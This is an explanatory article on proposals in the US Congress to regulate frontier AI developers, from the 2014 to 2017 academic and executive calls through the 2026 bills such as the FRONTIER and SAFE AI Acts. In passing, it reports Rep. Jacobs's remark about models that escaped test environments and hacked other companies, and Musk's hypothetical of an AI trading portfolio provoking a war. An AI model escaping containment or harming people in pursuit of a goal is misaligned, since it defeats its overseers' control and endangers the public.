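# Proposals to regulate AI companies in the United States Congress, from the first calls to 2026

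## What the proposals ask for, and how a bill becomes federal law

Proposals in the United States Congress to regulate AI companies would put the developers of advanced artificial intelligence under public control. They date from the mid-2010s, when technologists and legal scholars began to call for oversight. Members of Congress have since proposed advisory committees, disclosure rules, audits, liability for harm, licences and shutdown orders. Almost none of this has become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts fewer than 30 enacted laws among the hundreds of bills mentioning artificial intelligence introduced since 2017. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI as of early December 2026, when Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

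### Developers and users

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, drafters use measures that a company can check for itself: the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (a compute threshold), the company's revenue, or both. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations. An earlier draft from the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, also required a frontier developer to have gross revenue above $50 million. California's and New York's laws apply a revenue test only to "large" developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In the Great American AI Act draft, the "large" category began at $500 million, according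 to ArcaMax's published account.

These choices determine who has to comply, and they become outdated. Training methods improve, so a model of a given ability needs fewer operations each year and can fall below a fixed threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let an official in the Commerce Department revise the thresholds. Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, sets no number and lets the Secretary of Commerce decide where to draw the line. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have often been significant obstacles to legislation.

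Most AI bills in Congress regulate particular uses of AI, not frontier developers, and they bind whoever puts AI to those uses. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, includes bills to stop employers from relying mainly on automated systems in decisions about workers, to give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and face, and to make chatbot companies check users' ages. Rules on developers apply to the companies that build AI models. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) told businesses that the draft's requirements would not affect most companies that merely use AI models in their daily operations.

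The case for regulating the developer rests on the kind of harm the sponsors fear. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and may be dangerous before the company releases it. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, made this point about models that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act therefore covers a model's development and its use inside the company as well as its release. A rule on development is difficult because it has to rely partly on forecasts, whereas a rule on hiring deals with a wrong the law already recognises.

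### Degrees of control

The proposals run from weak to strong roughly as follows.

- *Advice.* A committee studies AI and reports to the government, and companies owe nothing.
- *Disclosure.* Companies publish how they manage risk and report serious incidents to the government; the AI Incident Reporting Act would allow them seven days.
- *Audit.* An outside body checks a company's safety practices or its models, once a year under the FRONTIER Act.
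- *Liability.* A court can make a company pay for harm after it has happened, as under the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue.
- *Licensing.* A company must have government permission before it develops or releases a model.
- *Power to halt.* An official can order a company to suspend or shut down a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes one version, which gives the power to the Department of Homeland Security.
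- *Ownership.* The public holds a stake in the company, or the government takes it over.

The order is only approximate. One large damages award could cost a company more than years of audits, and a power to halt that officials never use may constrain a company less than a licence it must seek for every release. Some bills also fall between two steps. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before they could sell them, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. This requirement is close to licensing, although the bill's title refers only to evaluation.

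Most of the recent bills combine several degrees of regulation. The FRONTIER Act includes disclosure, audits and a power to halt. The SAFE AI Act, a House proposal from late 2026, would place government evaluators inside the companies and add liability.

### Frameworks, drafts and bills

A framework is a published outline of what a law should contain. It has no legal text and no formal standing in Congress, though news reports often call proposals at this stage bills. In October 2026 Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, issued a framework built on six principles, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

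A discussion draft goes further because it contains legal text, but lawmakers circulate it for comment before introducing it. LawAI describes the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. On the day Cantwell released her framework, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

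An introduced bill has a sponsor, a number and a committee. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated 22 July 2026 and has a blank where the number belongs; the bill became H.R. 9925 the next day. A bill becomes law when both chambers have passed it in the same words and the President has signed it or failed to stop it.

The early stages can go quickly. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their outline on 19 November 2026 and followed it with a discussion draft on 2 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. The FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to get from discussion draft to introduced bill, which the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. By then the sponsors had narrowed the bill to the part on frontier oversight from a 269-page draft. A few members can draft and introduce a bill without anyone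 else's permission, but they need other people's consent at every step after that.

### From introduction to signature

Any member can introduce a bill. In the House, the Speaker then refers it to the committees that handle its subjects. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the FRONTIER Act going to Energy and Commerce and to Science, Space, and Technology. A committee's chair, a member of the majority party, decides whether to hold hearings and whether to schedule a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. No rule requires the chair to do either, and most bills go no further than committee.

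After markup, a bill still needs time on the House or Senate floor, where the majority's leaders control the calendar. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

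The two chambers vote under different rules. In the House, a simple majority is normally enough to pass a bill, though a faster procedure for uncontroversial bills requires two thirds. The Senate places few limits on debate, so opponents can keep a bill from coming to a vote. Cloture, the vote that ends debate, takes 60 of the 100 senators. A simple majority can then pass the bill. The Senate can skip this process if no senator objects.

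The other chamber has to pass the same text. If it changes anything, the two chambers must settle the differences and vote again. Bills often stop at this stage. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them, passed the Senate on 13 January 2026. A week later the House passed the AI for Main Street Act, which would help small businesses use AI. In August, Steptoe's tracker still listed each bill as passed by only one chamber.

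The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the President does nothing, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned and prevented its return.

A bill must complete all of these steps within a single Congress, which lasts two years. If it has not become law by then, it expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it and start over. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. That left one month to pass the bill, so introducing it then made sense mainly as preparation for the next Congress.

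Members of Congress also attach measures to bills that have to pass, such as the annual defence authorization act and the bills that fund the government. An attached measure needs no floor time of its own, and opponents have to remove it or vote against the whole package. Nearly half of the AI laws that the Congressional Research Service counted were provisions inside defence or spending bills. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which the Service considers arguably the most expansive of them, was part of a defence act that President Trump vetoed for unrelated reasons. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

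### Federal law in December 2026

The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2025 that Congress had enacted no law creating broad authority over the development or use of AI. That was still true eighteen months later. The only enacted measure in Steptoe's tracker, last updated on 3 August 2026, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which predates the Service's report by two weeks. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. It governs a use of AI and places no safety duties on training models. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 also contained AI provisions, but Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes them as covering how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

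The older statutes mostly organise the government's own work. The 2020 act set up an advisory committee, which produced more than 30 reports between 2022 and 2024, and a White House office to coordinate federal AI activity. Other acts promote research or require agencies to keep inventories of the AI they use. Federal agencies can also apply their existing powers to AI companies, as they would to any other business.

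The executive branch has gone further without a new statute. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's AI task force had given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. They also said the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. A later administration could drop such arrangements far more easily than repeal a law.

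### The main proposals, 2015 to 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the proposals varied widely. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Nine days later, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet department for AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The Office of Rep. Whitesides announced a much milder measure, which would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, track how much AI research AI systems are doing themselves.

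Bills that the table marks as pending will die on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

| Date | Proposal | Sponsors | Type of control | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Artificial Intelligence Development Act | Matthew Scherer, legal scholar | Certification, liability | Academic proposal only |
| Dec 2017 | FUTURE of AI Act | Cantwell (D), Young (R), Delaney (D) | Advice | Died January 2019 |
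| Mar 2018 | National Security Commission on AI | Stefanik (R) | Advice | Became law in the 2018 defence act |
| Mar 2020 | National AI Initiative Act | Johnson (D) | Advice, research | Became law in a defence act, January 2021 |
| Jun 2023 | No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Liability | Died January 2025 |
| Sep 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | Licensing, liability | Framework only |
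| Nov 2023 | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Disclosure | Cleared committee; died January 2025 |
| Dec 2023 | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Beyer (D), Eshoo (D) | Disclosure | Died January 2025 |
| Apr 2024 | Future of AI Innovation Act | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | Voluntary standards and testing | Cleared committee; died January 2025 |
| Dec 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Romney (R), Reed (D) | Licensing | Died January 2025 |
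| May 2025 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley (R), Obernolte (R) | Disclosure | Pending |
| Jun 2025 | RISE Act | Lummis (R) | Shield from liability, with conditions | Pending |
| Sep 2025 | AI LEAD Act | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | Liability | Pending |
| Sep 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Testing before release | Pending |
| 2026 | AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Sanders (I), Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Halt to construction | Pending |
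| Jun 2026 | Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Disclosure, audit | Discussion draft; source of the FRONTIER Act |
| Mid-2026 | AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (R) | Disclosure | Pending |
| Jul 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Power to halt | Pending |
| Jul 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Disclosure, audit, power to halt | Pending; Trahan later revised it without Obernolte |
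| 2026 | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides (D) and others | Monitoring by CAISI | Not law |
| Sep 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Senate negotiators | Duty of care, power to halt | Draft |
| Sep 2026 | Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (I) | Prohibition, new department | Not law |
| Oct 2026 | Cantwell framework | Cantwell (D) | Six principles | Framework only |
| Nov–Dec 2026 | SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Government testing, liability, power to halt | Discussion draft |
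| Dec 2026 | MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Licensing, audit | Pending |

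## The first calls to regulate AI developers, 2014 to 2017

Academics, writers and technology executives made the early calls for public control of AI developers in the United States. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in private practice, collected a few examples while writing his own proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. His paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) cites an academic article by the British scholar Perri 6 and a 12 September 2014 piece in the online magazine *Slate* that urged lawmakers to legislate on AI "early and often".

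By then, politicians had begun to address particular automated technologies. Nevada passed a law on driverless cars in 2011. Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to plan for drones in the national airspace by 2015, and congressional committees held hearings on drones and high-speed trading programs. These measures and hearings did not address AI as a whole or the companies that developed it.

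### An advisory commission and a warning

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought the machine-by-machine approach was failing. His September 2014 paper for Brookings, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, begins with Toyota drivers who had complained that their cars accelerated on their own. The federal road safety agency could not tell whether the software was to blame, so it borrowed engineers from NASA, who cleared the software in 2011. Calo doubted that agencies could keep borrowing NASA engineers. In Nevada, legislators had defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that the law covered ordinary cars with crash-avoidance systems, and they had to repeal it and start again.

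Calo proposed a small federal commission of engineers and lawyers. It would fund basic research, advise other agencies and lawmakers at every level of government, and file briefs in court cases that depended on complex software. It would make no rules, at least at first. Calo called a general enforcement regime "highly undesirable" at such an early stage, but wanted the beginnings of an agency in place that could regulate in earnest if robotics became as important as cars or broadcasting.

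That second aim worried libertarians. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* cited bureaucratic precedents as reasons to doubt Calo's good intentions for an advisory body. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) complained that Calo had left out the National Robotics Initiative and two congressional caucuses that already worked on the subject. Calo had conceded that existing bodies, such as the White House science office, could in theory hold the expertise, and argued only that a body with a new mandate would do it better. His case for the commission therefore rested on administrative convenience and did not depend on AI being especially dangerous.

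Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat when answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 October 2014. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps at both the national and international level, to make sure "we don't do something very foolish". Musk had already invested in an AI company, Vicarious, and had told a television interviewer that he wanted to keep an eye on the field.

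Musk's remark was short and did not say how regulation would work. It attracted attention because of who made it. Scherer observed that people often fear new technology, but that leaders of the industry were now voicing that fear. He also noted that Musk had set aside the scepticism about regulation common among Silicon Valley's business leaders.

### Altman's list

Another executive, Sam Altman, published the first detailed list of duties for AI developers on his personal blog in March 2015. He was then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and he co-founded OpenAI nine months later. In the post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked the US government and all other governments to regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence".

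Altman wanted a new agency because, he said, the government had "broken all trust with the tech community", probably a reference to the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. The agency's rules would have to cover both people who deliberately misused a system, for example against financial markets or air traffic control, and systems that behaved unpredictably without anyone intending harm.

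Regulators' first task would be to observe progress. They would look worldwide for groups that were training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but would not have to disclose how they had built them.

Altman next proposed development safeguards that would start once a project passed "a certain checkpoint", though he did not say where that checkpoint should be. For example, developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection, have a human approve each round of improvement before self-improving software began the next, and let outside reviewers inspect certain parts of the code. Altman doubted that any of this would stop more than accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link.

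Altman's third and most ambitious item would require the first superhuman system to follow three operating rules: cause no harm to humanity, detect other such systems without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. He admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules into a machine, so he wanted the government to fund research, especially safety research, by groups that complied with the regulations. The last item was a longer-term plan for living alongside such systems, which he thought could wait.

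Altman expected the rules to work mainly by making it hard for projects that ignored them to find funding, since most venture investors and large companies do not want to break major laws. He accepted that a lone inventor might evade the rules, but thought a well-funded group of very able people was more likely to build the technology. He answered the objection that regulation would hand the lead to another country by saying that "a little bit of regulation" would not overcome the head start of American companies.

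The post includes thanks to several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario", meaning Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic. Another was Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute devoted to the risks of advanced AI. Scherer also thanks Muehlhauser, for comments on the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. The early advocates of regulation were a small circle, and some of them went on to run the companies that the later bills would regulate.

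Several of Altman's items have close counterparts in federal proposals, though a resemblance does not prove that any drafter had read the post.

| Altman's item, 2015 | A later counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A new agency | Sanders's bill for a Cabinet department for AI (2026) | Sanders would also ban superintelligence; the FRONTIER Act relies on the existing Commerce Department |
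| Companies periodically show regulators their capabilities | AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025); SAFE AI Act (2026) | Officials would test the models themselves or work inside the companies |
| Safeguards past a checkpoint | FRONTIER Act (2026) | The line is 10^26 operations, and crossing it brings disclosure and audits, not isolated computers |
| Human approval of each round of self-improvement | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (2026) | CAISI would track the use of AI in AI research, without approving it |
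| Third-party code review | Annual audits under the FRONTIER Act | Auditors check safety practices, not specified parts of the code |
| Research funding | National AI Initiative Act (2020) | Support for AI research in general, not a reward for complying with safety rules |

None of these bills includes anything like the built-in operating rules. The items that lasted were ones an official could check from outside, by watching a demonstration or reading an auditor's report.

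### An FDA for algorithms

Altman said little in his post about what the new agency would do if a company showed it something alarming. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016) proposed giving such an agency a veto, modeled on that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, circulated the paper in March 2016, and a law review published it the following year.

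The agency would begin by sorting algorithms according to how well people could predict and explain them. Type 0, the "white box", only follows fixed instructions. Type 1 is not fixed in its behavior but is easy to predict and explain. Type 2, the "black box", has properties that are difficult or impossible to predict or explain. Type 3 matches human intelligence, and Type 4 can improve itself repeatedly. Tutt expected the vast majority of algorithms to fall into the lower types and face no federal scrutiny.

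For the rest, the agency could choose among increasingly strict rules. It could set performance standards, such as a requirement that a self-driving car be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% statistical confidence, a figure based on the risk of human driving in 2012. It could require disclosure, ranging from a general notice of likely errors to publication of technical details. The strictest option was approval before release, which would require a company to prove that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use. The agency could attach conditions to its approval, for example by allowing a driving system on motorways only. Selling an unapproved algorithm, or using an approved one outside its conditions, could bring legal penalties.

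Tutt argued that lawsuits would come too slowly and be too blunt to keep unsafe products off the market. An algorithm may make a choice no human would have made, and it can be hard to say whether that choice was an error. Even after a clear failure, investigators may be unable to tell whether the code, the training data or bad luck caused it. Responsibility may then be divided among the author of the code, the seller of the data and a customer who modified the product.

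The paper also argued against leaving regulation to the states or to existing agencies. It said state rules would produce a "checkerboard" of safety standards that was more likely to stifle innovation than promote it. This was an early form of the argument over preemption that now divides Congress. Existing agencies, it said, would regulate the same algorithm differently if one company put it in a car and another put it in a drone.

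Tutt used the FDA's history to argue that Congress should create the AI agency before a disaster happened. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, without testing it for toxicity, and more than a hundred people died, most of them children. The next year Congress passed a law authorising review of drugs before sale. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The FDA had held up its approval in the United States, and Congress then tightened the rules on drug trials. But this history also makes early action on AI look unlikely, because by this account Congress gave the FDA its main powers only after people had died.

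The comparison with medicines also fits general-purpose models poorly. A drug company seeks approval for a stated use, and a trial measures how patients with that condition respond. Tutt's examples, a driving system and a program that screens job applicants, also have stated uses. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer has not thought of, so it is much harder to prove "safe for its intended use". Tutt did foresee more general systems, as Types 3 and 4, but offered no performance standard for them. The idea persisted nonetheless, and R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* later found that policymakers were considering an agency of that name together with licences for powerful systems.

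### Certification in exchange for limited liability

Scherer posted a first version of the proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act on 31 May 2015, and the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* published the full article in spring 2016. Scherer rejected the veto that Tutt wanted, so companies would not need permission to sell an AI system. But companies without a certificate would face a much greater risk from lawsuits than companies with one.

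Scherer based this design on his view of what each branch of government does well. Legislatures have democratic authority but little expertise, so Congress would set the law's aims, which were that AI should be safe, secure, under human control and aligned with human interests. An independent agency of specialists would decide what those aims required in practice. Courts are good at establishing facts after an accident, so they would decide who pays. Scherer thought they were poorly placed to judge a technology's general safety, because a lawsuit concerns one accident and relies on experts hired by the two sides.

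Certification would work in stages.

1. The agency's board writes a definition of AI, which the legislature must ratify because it fixes the limits of the agency's power. The board also publishes the standards for a certificate, such as the risk of physical harm and the means of human control.
2. The developer tests the system in a closed environment under the agency's rules. The rules might forbid testing on networked computers, on robots, or on systems above a certain level of computing power. While testing stays within the rules, the developer is exempt from the strict liability that uncertified systems otherwise carry.
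3. The developer applies, handing over the complete source code, a description of the hardware and software used in testing, the results, and anything else relevant to safety.
4. The agency's staff run their own tests and grant or refuse the certificate. They can limit it to certain settings or safety procedures. New versions of a certified system go through a shorter review.

The certificate would change what an injured person has to prove. For a certified system, the victim would have to show negligence, meaning that someone failed to take reasonable care in designing, making or operating it. For an uncertified system, the law would impose strict liability, so the victim would only have to show that the system caused the harm. That liability would also be "joint and several", so the victim could collect the whole sum from any company that developed, sold or operated the system, and that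 company would have to recover the others' shares itself.

A program for reading medical scans might miss a tumour, causing the patient a $1 million loss. If the program were certified, the patient could recover money only by proving that someone was careless. If it were not, the patient could claim the full $1 million from the developer, the distributor or the hospital, even if all of them had been careful. If the distributor had altered a certified program before selling it, a judge would hold a pretrial hearing to determine at what point the program stopped matching the certified version. Only the companies responsible from that point on would lose the certificate's protection.

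A simple calculation, which Scherer does not make, gives the size of the incentive. Let *H* be the total harm a company expects its system to cause, *q* the share of that harm for which victims could prove negligence, and *C* the cost of certification. Without a certificate the company expects to pay *H*. With one it expects to pay *qH + C*. Certification is therefore worth buying when

*C < (1 − q)H*.

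If the expected harm is $10 million and victims could prove negligence for 30% of it, certification saves the company money if it costs less than $7 million. The company therefore has reason to certify a risky product but not a harmless one. The hospital and the distributor also have reason to avoid uncertified products, because either could have to pay all the damages.

The incentive weakens where the possible harm is very large. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost a hundred times its assets than one that would just bankrupt it. For certified systems, Scherer proposed a public fund to compensate victims if every company involved was insolvent, but the fund would not deter the companies. Scherer accepted that FDA-style approval before sale might be necessary "if AI truly poses a catastrophic risk". The choice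 between Scherer's scheme and Tutt's therefore depends partly on how bad the worst accident could be.

Scherer also acknowledged that AI is hard to regulate before it causes harm. Developers can work in scattered places with little physical infrastructure, using components designed without coordination, and outsiders may not be able to detect dangerous features in the result. Scherer still thought regulation was feasible because large corporations were doing a growing share of the work. That judgement has held up well. Later bills could set thresholds based on revenue and computing power because only a few rich companies with enormous data centres were training the most capable models.

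Scherer ended the article with alternatives he considered at least as plausible as his own proposal: public subsidies for safety research, compulsory insurance, or laws requiring developers to publish their code. Congress never took up the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. Members who later wrote liability bills also relied on lawsuits, but their bills did not include the certifying agency Scherer had proposed.

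### The case for waiting

Most of the experts who advised government in 2016 did not want a new regulator. In September, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, known as AI100, published a report by seventeen authors, including Calo. Its policy chapter, *Guidelines for the Future*, predicts that pressure for "more" and "tougher" regulation is inevitable. The authors feared that misunderstanding and scare stories would turn the public against technologies that could benefit everyone, and they called that outcome a "tragic mistake". They thought rules that stifled innovation or drove it abroad would do similar damage.

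The AI100 report drew its evidence from a study of privacy law by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, which compared the United States with four European countries. In Spain and France, where the rules were strict and detailed, companies concentrated on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany set vaguer goals but had tough transparency requirements and meaningful enforcement, and companies there hired privacy staff and adapted their products. The AI100 report called for regulators to encourage the same practices in AI companies.

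This is a good argument against detailed rulebooks but a weaker one against any new law, since the companies that behaved well in the study were under broad legal mandates that regulators enforced, and AI developers were under no such mandate. The authors also worried about different harms than Musk and Altman did. According to Quartz's *Not even brightest minds in artificial intelligence can tell you*, they expected harm from the side effects of useful products, such as lost privacy and lost jobs, and found no way to regulate AI as a whole.

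The Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. It contained 23 policy recommendations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016). According to the report, the consensus among people who submitted comments was that broad regulation of AI research would be inadvisable at that time, and that agencies should adapt existing rules where AI changed the risks. The report also recommended that the government monitor the progress of AI, including by meeting with companies. This was close to Altman's first item, but the meetings would be voluntary and no agency could act on what it learned.

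Seven weeks later Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Cruz's main concern, according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, was that the United States might cede leadership to China and Russia. Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, worried about jobs and cited Musk's prediction that robots would take many of them. According to Inverse, Nelson asked what the country would do if a whole occupation suddenly disappeared.

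The four witnesses came from Microsoft, NASA, Carnegie Mellon University and OpenAI. OpenAI's witness was Greg Brockman, its co-founder and chief technology officer. OpenAI's two chairmen, Altman and Musk, had each called for regulation within the previous two years or so, but *Statement of Greg Brockman* asked for neither an agency nor mandatory safeguards. It recommended more money for basic research, citing an estimate that the ideal amount was two to four times actual spending. It also asked the government to run public contests to measure what AI systems could do, to monitor the field and forecast its progress, and to talk with companies about what information officials needed. Brockman left safety work to researchers and voluntary groups, but he wanted developers to consider safety early. He cited the Internet as a warning, because its designers had added security as an afterthought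 and companies were still dealing with the consequences.

Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, asked for regulation that would help companies bring products to market. Moore (2016) told senators that without new rules in fields such as driverless cars, American inventions would "take root abroad". He also asked for research into a "science of safety" for systems that keep learning, because the usual ways of verifying software did not fully apply to them. Most of his testimony was about international competition for talent. He estimated that one expert graduate added $5 million to $10 million to a company's profits.

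The subcommittee was responsible for competitiveness, and it heard little about controlling AI. Its witnesses ran laboratories that depended on grants and recruits, and they had come to describe what those laboratories needed. But their position had a reasonable basis, because in 2016 a senator who wanted to regulate AI could have pointed to few victims and would have had trouble saying which products the law should cover.

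### Musk and the governors

Musk made the opposing case to elected officials on 15 July 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, a transcript, records Musk arguing that government normally regulates an industry only after "a whole bunch of bad things happen", a public outcry and years of resistance from companies. He said this had been tolerable with cars, aircraft and drugs, whose failures harmed some people but not society as a whole, whereas with AI a reaction would come too late.

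He also argued that competition discourages caution. A company that held back would lose to one that did not, and its shareholders would ask why it was moving slowly. Only a regulator, in his view, could tell every company to pause at once and make sure its systems were safe. This argument does not assume that anyone is reckless, and it explains why the head of a company might want to be regulated.

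Higgins, in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules*, reported that Musk proposed an agency that would first gain insight into the development of AI and then make rules. "Right now the government doesn't even have insight," Musk told the governors, adding that people would be extremely afraid once they knew more. He expected most AI companies to "squawk" about innovation but doubted that they would leave the country. GeekWire recounted his hypothetical example of the danger, in which an AI system told to maximise the value of a portfolio of defence shares might try to start a war by routing a passenger jet over a conflict zone and tipping off the combatants that an enemy aircraft was coming. Musk gave the governors no evidence from the advanced systems he said he had seen.

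The governors were divided over Musk's call for regulation. Spokane Public Radio's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported that Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulation, was surprised to hear a call for rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, had thought about Musk's remarks more than anything else at the meeting, and suggested that governors of both parties work together on possible solutions. He also took the point that regulating an established industry means taking something away from people who already have it. When both governors pressed Musk for specifics, he repeated that the first step was better understanding, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors*.

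Others, including Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, rejected the premise. LeCun told the same radio network that a desire to dominate does not come with intelligence, and that people who feared a robot takeover were projecting human motives onto machines. If he was right, ordinary safety law could deal with AI one product at a time.

Ducey and Musk disagreed about how to respond to uncertainty, but they and nearly everyone else in the debate agreed that the government did not know enough. Both advocates and sceptics of regulation also assumed that the most powerful systems were some way off. Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably still decades away". Brockman reminded senators that advanced AI had seemed just around the corner for decades. Advocates concluded that the country should use the time to build an agency, because legislation is slow and AI might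 advance quickly. Tutt warned that regulation could go from "too soon" to "too late" almost at once. Sceptics concluded that rules written in the meantime would probably fit the wrong technology.

Each conclusion has some support. A statute built around Calo's robots, or Tutt's standards for cars and share-trading programs, would have needed heavy revision to cover the general-purpose chatbots that arrived in late 2022. Altman's list would have needed less, because it was based on what a system could do rather than on a type of product. But the sceptics wanted to study AI before legislating, and Congress had still passed no law on the safety of such models when they reached the public. In 2023 Altman testified before Congress for the first time and asked the Senate to introduce licensing.

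Few people opposed Musk's proposal that governments study AI, and in the short run that was the part of his proposal that prevailed. By August, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) was describing a more pragmatic Musk. In December, members of Congress introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have set up a committee to study AI.

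## The case for studying AI before regulating it

Members of Congress who wanted to study AI before regulating it argued that they did not understand the technology well enough to write good rules. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a national commission on AI in June 2023. According to the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023), he wanted Congress to act but to be "humble" about what its members did not know. His Republican co-sponsor, Ken Buck of Colorado, wanted Congress to hear from experts before the government acted in an emerging field.

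Early rules might also address the wrong problems. Nextgov's *Congress wants to set the stage for AI regs* reported that R Street, a libertarian think tank, had advised the sponsors of the FUTURE of AI Act in 2017 against creating a commission that could make rules. Caleb Watney, who worked on technology policy there, said people knew so little about how AI would develop, and how fast, that any specific rule was very unlikely to have its intended effect. He feared that a ban in the United States or Europe would push AI development to rival powers. But he favoured tighter rules for the government's own use of AI, because a biased program does more damage when it helps decide who gets bail or a tax audit.

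The bill's definition of AI illustrates the problem. It included any set of techniques, such as machine learning, that seeks to approximate a cognitive task, which would cover a spam filter. R Street Institute's *Washington's growing AI anxiety* warned that later laws might build on the definition and misapply it. The breadth was harmless in a bill that only set up a committee, but if Congress had used the same definition to require a licence or an annual audit, many ordinary software companies would have had to comply. The compute thresholds in the 2026 bills rely on the fact that the most capable models come from the companies that use the most computing power, which was not yet clear in 2017.

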